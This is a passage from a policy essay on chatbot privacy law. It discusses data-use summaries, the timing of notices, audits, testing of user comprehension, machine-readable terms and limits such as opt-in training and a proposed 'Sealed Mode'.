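Separate rows are therefore better than any single score, provided the law defines the numbers in them. For retention, the law could require two figures, one for a user who keeps the default settings and one for a user who deletes a chat the same day. Consumer groups could then publish grades with their own weights, without the free-speech problems of a government grade.

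### Timing and coverage

A notice at sign-up comes before the company holds any chats, but it does not reach people who never sign up. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* mentions ads for people who are not logged in, and Google's Gemini notice does not apply to signed-out users, whose chats fall under Google's general privacy policy. The duty to give notice should therefore start with a person's first message, whether or not they have an account or pay. This wording would also avoid the doubt over free accounts in Connecticut's subscription law.

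The law must also define where a product ends. Gemini users can open small Google Labs apps, called Gems, inside Gemini, but these apps belong to a separate Google experiment with different data terms. Christakis recommends that companies notify users at the moment a chatbot shares their data with another service and let them stop it.

A second notice, shown when someone is about to share something sensitive, would reach the man with the hospital letter before he shared it. The technology to do this seems to be available. OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, so its systems must already try to recognise them. They could use the same signal to show the data-use summary, with a switch beside it to allow or refuse training on the user's chats.

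False alarms would be a problem. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 chats are sensitive, and the detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It would show 45 useful notices and about 48 pointless ones, and users might soon dismiss them all. Limiting the notice to uploaded documents and showing it once per topic would reduce the annoyance, but would miss some confessions typed into an ordinary chat.

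The trigger for notifying users of changed terms needs to be narrower than it is now. Anthropic lists seven updates to its privacy policy between December 2024 and July 2026. Only the September 2025 update, which altered training and retention, clearly changed an answer in the table, though the July 2026 update may have affected the row on sharing. A law that required an in-product notice only when an answer changed would have interrupted Claude's users once or twice in that time instead of seven times. OpenAI promises only to post the new version with its date, unless the law requires more.

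Old chats should stay under the old terms unless the user agrees otherwise. Anthropic (2025) came close to this when it applied its new training terms only to new or resumed chats.

A rule could reasonably require small companies to publish the summary too. A company should know what it does with chats, and one that does can fill in the eight rows in an afternoon. The TLDR Act's exemption for small businesses makes more sense for expensive duties, such as customer surveys.

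### Checking that the summary is true

Regulators would need access to company records to catch a false summary. OpenAI, for example, states that it logs all staff and contractor access to users' content, so an examiner could compare those logs with what the company's summary says about human review. To test deletion, the examiner could open accounts, delete some marked chats and search the company's systems for them 31 days later. Checking whether chats were used for training would take more work, because it would mean following them from the main database into the training files. But a company needs to be able to trace that path anyway to honour opt-outs.

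Christakis would also let users do some of the checking. Where feasible, companies would tell users when a conversation goes to human review, or give them a log of the kinds of access that have occurred. Companies would need an exception for abuse investigations, since notifying a suspect could compromise the investigation.

The summary should bind the company, unlike the one the TLDR Act would require. If the summary and the full terms conflict, the version that is better for the user should apply. The regulator could give companies that use its model form correctly the kind of protection from liability that lenders have, but that protection should cover only the form's layout and wording, not inaccurate answers.

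### Testing customers instead of forms

In *Performance-Based Consumer Law* (2015), the law professor Lauren Willis argues that companies have the skill to inform customers but often have good reason to confuse them. If a regulator prescribes a disclosure document, a company can undermine it with a distracting screen or a reassuring slogan. Willis would instead require the company to demonstrate, through independent testing of its actual customers, that enough of them understand the key facts, and would let the company choose how to teach them.

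For chatbots, a regulator might survey 400 randomly chosen users a week after they signed up. It could ask whether the company trains on their chats, whether staff may read them, how long the company keeps a deleted chat and how to opt out of training. The company would pass if at least 80% answered each question correctly.

Such a pass mark can be weaker than it looks, because people guess. On a yes-or-no question, if a share *k* of users know the answer and the rest pick at random, a score of 80% means

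*k* + (1 − *k*)/2 = 0.80

so *k* = 0.60, and four users in ten don't know. With four possible answers, about 73% would have to know. Chance also affects the sample. With 400 people, the margin of error is about four percentage points, so a company whose true score was 78% could pass by luck.

In the UK survey by Malki and colleagues, only 28.9% of chatbot users knew that they could opt out of training, so even 60% would be a large improvement.

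Unlike any disclosure form, Willis's approach has the advantage of letting a company pass the test by changing its product. If most users believe that deleting a chat deletes every copy, the company can either spend money correcting them or delete every copy. The second option may be cheaper, and it protects the users who would have failed the test.

Companies could also game the test. The evening before the survey, a company could message every user that it trains on their chats. It could also make new users repeat a quiz until they passed, even if they later forgot the answer. It could steer away older or less educated people who were likely to lower its score. If it chose the questions, it could pick easy ones. The regulator would have to run the survey itself, at unannounced times and with changing questions, and check whom the company had turned away.

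Passing the test would still not show that users had a real choice. Among the parents whom Ma and colleagues tested, understanding a policy made almost no difference to whether they accepted it. A chatbot company could teach 95% of its users that it trains on their chats and keep training on nearly all of those chats. The test suits facts that users can act on, such as where to find the switch.

### Software that reads the terms

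People might not need to understand the terms if software could compare them. But the comparison could be wrong if companies supplied inaccurate data, as many websites did with the Platform for Privacy Preferences (P3P), which became a web standard in 2002. P3P let a website publish its privacy practices as short codes, which a browser could check against the user's preferences before accepting a cookie. Leon and colleagues (2010), in *Token Attempt*, collected the codes of 33,139 websites and found errors in 11,176, about a third. Thousands of sites used the same invalid code, which had circulated as a way to stop Internet Explorer from blocking their cookies. Few people saw the codes, and sites faced little risk for getting them wrong.

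The TLDR Act's machine-readable tags could fail in the same way without regular checks and penalties. A regulator could reduce this risk by requiring companies to publish the data-use summary itself in machine-readable form, so that programs and people read the same text.

AI tools can now work from ordinary legal text, without tags. *Empowering Users in Digital Privacy Management through Interactive LLM-Based Agents* (Sun, Zhou and Jiang, 2025) tested a chatbot that guided people through a website's privacy policy. In a study of 100 people, those with the chatbot scored an average of 2.6 out of 3 for comprehension and took 5.5 minutes, while those without it scored 1.8 and took 15.8 minutes. Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one can read every document a chatbot company publishes in far less time than a person needs to read one of them.

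Better models will remove some errors but not all. The people who coded six AI contracts for Pandit and colleagues disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Usually one coder had reported something that the other had not, and software should help most with these omissions because it doesn't get tired. But sometimes the two coders reported different things. In such cases, a tool may give a confident answer even though the contract doesn't contain a clear one. No tool can extract a fact that the company left out, or discover from a help page that the company ignores its own policy.

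A user also has to trust whoever supplies the tool. Someone who asks ChatGPT to assess OpenAI's terms is relying on a product made by the company that wrote them.

Software may be more useful for carrying out a choice than for explaining one. With Global Privacy Control, a person's browser sends each website they visit a request not to sell or share their data. OpenAI accepts this signal as an opt-out from sharing limited data with its marketing partners. A law could require chatbot companies to treat a similar signal as a refusal to let a person's data be used for training, so people could decide once instead of finding a separate switch in every product. The signal would also have to work in phone apps, where a browser setting has no effect.

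### Limits instead of notice

All these designs still leave users to protect themselves. OpenAI tells people not to enter sensitive information that they would not want reviewed, and Anthropic advises them to be careful with health records. But both companies sell products that are good at explaining hospital letters, which gives people a reason to share them. Christakis, citing the European Data Protection Board, objects that such warnings risk shifting responsibility onto users while the product's design still encourages them to confide.

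His ten recommendations include putting a standard notice of human review in the chat interface, stating how long the company keeps reviewed chats, and describing which suppliers and teams can read chats in plain text. But most of the ten would change the product: companies would let people keep their chat history while refusing training, stop a rating from overriding an opt-out, and make retention independent of the training choice.

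Christakis's most original proposal is "Sealed Mode", a clearly labelled part of the chatbot for topics such as health. It would have no training on chats, no ads, strict limits on retention and as little human access as possible. Details from these chats would not influence answers elsewhere in the product. Encryption and similar techniques would enforce some of these limits, so users would not depend entirely on the company's promises. Christakis thinks this could be feasible at scale, but he leaves the technical design open and accepts that his recommendations need testing.

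Sealed Mode would go further than today's temporary chats, which companies can still read to investigate abuse, but people would still have to find it and choose it. A chatbot could offer to switch when someone uploads a hospital letter, or switch automatically. The name might also suggest more privacy than the mode provides, since courts could still demand chats that the company was able to read. Very strict limits on access could also make it harder to notice a user in danger.

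A simpler alternative is for Congress to change the rules for everyone, by making training opt-in, as the AI CONSENT Act would have done, or by banning the use of health chats in advertising. Evidence for this approach includes the CARD Act, whose limits on card fees saved borrowers far more than a prominent disclosure did.

Critics can reply that a limit also binds people who don't want it. Most of the chatbot users in the UK survey were not very worried about training. Some would happily contribute their chats to a better model, and a ban would prevent that.

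Limits may also raise prices or make free products worse. OpenAI already offers free users an ad-free version of ChatGPT with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image generation. If Congress banned all advertising in chatbots, OpenAI might give every free user something like that version. A ban on targeting ads with past chats would probably cost the company less, since it could still choose ads based on the current conversation.

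The drawbacks of limiting training are harder to estimate. Until 2025, Anthropic trained Claude on users' chats only if they opted in, so a company can operate without training on everyone's chats. Anthropic then dropped that policy, however. If every company had to ask users first, none would lose ground to a rival with a looser policy, although all might improve their models more slowly.

Changing the default may also achieve less than its supporters expect. In *When Nudges Fail* (2013), Willis examines a 2010 rule that required US banks to get a customer's consent before charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and most debit card purchases. Banks wanted the fees and campaigned for consent, and many of the customers with the most overdrafts agreed. Card issuers, by contrast, mostly let over-limit fees disappear under a similar rule that year. A chatbot company that valued its training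 data could press for consent as the banks did, for example by asking at every login until the user gave in. An opt-in law would need to limit how often a company could ask and require the buttons for accepting and refusing to be equally prominent.

Lawmakers can treat the rows of the summary differently. In the Consumer Reports survey that Christakis cites, only 5% of US adults accepted chatbot companies selling or sharing health information for purposes that affect the consumer, such as targeted advertising, so a ban on that would disappoint few people. Fewer than 29% accepted the use of health information for training. A ban would overrule too many people in that case, but too few accept the practice to justify allowing it unless users opt out, so requiring consent fits better. Retention is more a matter of taste, since some people want to keep last year's chats and others want them deleted.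 A clearly stated retention period, with a setting beside it, may be enough.
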